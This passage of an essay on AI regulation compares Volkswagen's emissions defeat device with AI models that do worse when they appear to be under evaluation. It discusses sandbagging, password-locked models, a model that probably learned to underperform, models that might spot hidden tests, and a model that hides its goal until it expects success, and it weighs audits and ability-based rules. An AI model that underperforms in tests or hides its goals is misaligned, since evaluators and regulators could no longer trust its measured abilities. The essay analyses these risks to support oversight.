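Car regulators have dealt with products that behave differently in tests. A defeat device is a part of a vehicle's design, including software, that makes the emission controls less effective in conditions expected in normal driving. American and EU laws ban such devices, with limited exceptions, such as to protect the engine.

Volkswagen's software recognised the standard laboratory test from signals such as steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on ordinary roads. In 2013, researchers from West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them on public roads. One of the Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

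This did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions and offered a software update. California regulators continued testing and found that the update made little difference. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesel models until it explained the results. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed test-detecting software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. Security researchers later found the detection logic in the code.

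The closest parallel is a password-locked model, which a developer has trained to do badly on certain tests. A similar law for AI could forbid developers to release a model that performs worse when it appears to be under evaluation than on comparable work in normal use. The law would need an exception for models that openly refuse dangerous requests, since developers have good reasons to train them to do that.

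The equivalent of a road test would be to measure planning in real use. If a model solved 20% of routing problems that look like tests but 60% of equally hard ones sent by delivery companies, an inspector would have good reason to ask the developer for an explanation. Some difference can arise without cheating, as with cars. When the EU introduced road tests for new car models in 2017, it initially allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, partly because road conditions vary and portable instruments are less accurate. An AI regulator could also allow a margin, after measuring how much scores normally differ between realistic and artificial versions of a problem.

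The comparison with car emissions testing is limited because an instrument in the exhaust pipe measures the pollutant itself, in the laboratory or on the motorway, while no instrument measures search from a model's answers. Observing the model in normal use therefore only gives the tester more behaviour to interpret. A model that searches but never benefits from it would behave the same way in tests and in normal use.

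Engineers also wrote Volkswagen's software on purpose, and investigators could question them and read their emails. A model can learn to underperform without anyone intending it, as GPT-6 Astra probably did. A law that punished only deliberate cheating would miss such cases, so the law would also have to hold developers responsible for behaviour they should have found. A car can't detect an instrument attached to its exhaust pipe, but a capable model might detect some tests that inspectors had hidden among ordinary requests.

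### Claims that evidence could support

A developer can make more modest claims that a court could check. One might read:

> In October 2026, an independent evaluator gave version 4.2 of the model 300 new path-star graphs, each with five arms of six links. The model had to name the first node without writing anything else. It was right 60 times, which is what guessing would produce on average. We estimate with 95% confidence that it can solve no more than about 5% of such graphs under these conditions.

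This claim is clear about the task and the uncertainty. Putting it under the headline "Tests show that the model does not plan" would still mislead readers, because the model might plan in other tasks or with a different prompt.

Claims can also rest on the network's design or on an examination of its internals.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model did no better than guessing on these 300 graphs | Answers and a checking program | Little, apart from errors in the test |
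| It shows no signs of planning beyond depth d on this type of graph, under this protocol | Scores at each depth, with strong elicitation | The model may be sandbagging or need different training |
| It can do at most N operations in sequence between readable outputs | The network's design | A short search may fit within N |
| Inspectors found no comparison of plans during these tasks, using these methods | Weights and activations | The methods may miss an unfamiliar form of search |
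| The model performs no internal search | Nothing that researchers can yet provide for a large language model | Any of the above |

The measured depth limit can depend on how the evaluator trained the model, as it did in *The Depth Ceiling*. A certificate that makes a claim about depth d should therefore list every training method the evaluator tried, along with the prompts, number of attempts and amount of filler.

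Claims about the network's design can be stronger because they don't depend on how the model behaves during tests. They are also easy to check in the EU, where the Code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of each model's architecture and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

### What access to the model would add

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper and colleagues, explains how white-box access lets auditors attack a model more effectively, interpret its internals and fine-tune it. It also recommends "outside-the-box" access, which includes the training data, code, documentation and internal evaluation results.

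For planning, these records could show whether the developer trained the model on the test puzzles, rewarded it for looking ahead, or saw signs of search and left them out of the certificate. Earlier versions of the model could also help. If an earlier version solved four-step graphs and the final one fails them, the auditor should ask what changed.

White-box access would be most useful for disproving a certificate that a model does no internal search. If an auditor finds two competing routes in the activations, and editing the estimated outcome of one makes the model switch to the other, that is strong evidence of search. Failing to find such routes is weaker evidence that the model doesn't search, because researchers needed several years to work out much of the procedure in the DRC, and leading language models are many thousands of times larger.

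Even an incomplete examination can raise the probability that the certificate is true. Suppose search was 50% likely before testing. If the examination cut the share of searching models that escape detection from 20% to 5%, the developer could barely meet the illustrative 95% standard. A court should therefore give more weight to a second kind of evidence than to thousands of additional puzzles.

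Existing laws provide some of this access. The Code allows evaluators to see activations and training data "as appropriate", so a signatory could argue that a particular evaluation doesn't require them. The Illinois General Assembly gave compliance auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, but they might not need the weights for it.

Developers worry about leaks because anyone who obtained the weights could copy the model. Illinois lets them restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to work on the developer's premises. It also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and from making payment depend on the result. An auditor of planning claims would need similar independence, plus enough computing power and permission to run new experiments on the model.

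### Regulating what a model can do

Lawmakers could avoid the question of search by regulating abilities instead. A rule might apply to any model that can complete a project of a certain length without human help, however it does so. Current laws largely do this already. California and Illinois define catastrophic risk by what a model might do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

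*Position* (2025), a paper about regulating AI agents, proposes a rule more closely related to planning. It argues that regulators should look at the sequences of actions an agent can carry out on its own, rather than the computing power used to train it.

An ability-based rule covers a model that does harm through heuristics, one that searches in its chain of thought and one that uses an outside search program. Developers can't escape it by arguing about the definition of search or by moving the search to another part of the system. A regulator can also prove that a model has crossed the threshold by showing that it completes the task, without explaining how.

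Proving that a model is below the threshold is harder, because weak elicitation and sandbagging can lower its score. But regulators can leave a safety margin. In the 8-puzzle experiments, better prompts raised GPT-5-Thinking's success rate from 8% to 30%. If gaps of this size are common, a regulator concerned about models that succeed 40% of the time might require stronger testing of any model that scores above 10%. Similarly, when a signatory wants to treat a new model as no riskier than an older one, the Code requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information.

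The main objection to an ability-based rule is that a model's abilities don't reveal its goals. Two models might do equally well on the same test projects even if one of them searches for ways to pursue its own objective and acts on it only when it expects to succeed. The rule would treat both models alike. Lawmakers could partly address this by requiring a white-box audit of any model above an ability threshold. The developer would have to report any signs of search that the auditors found, but would not have to certify that there was none.
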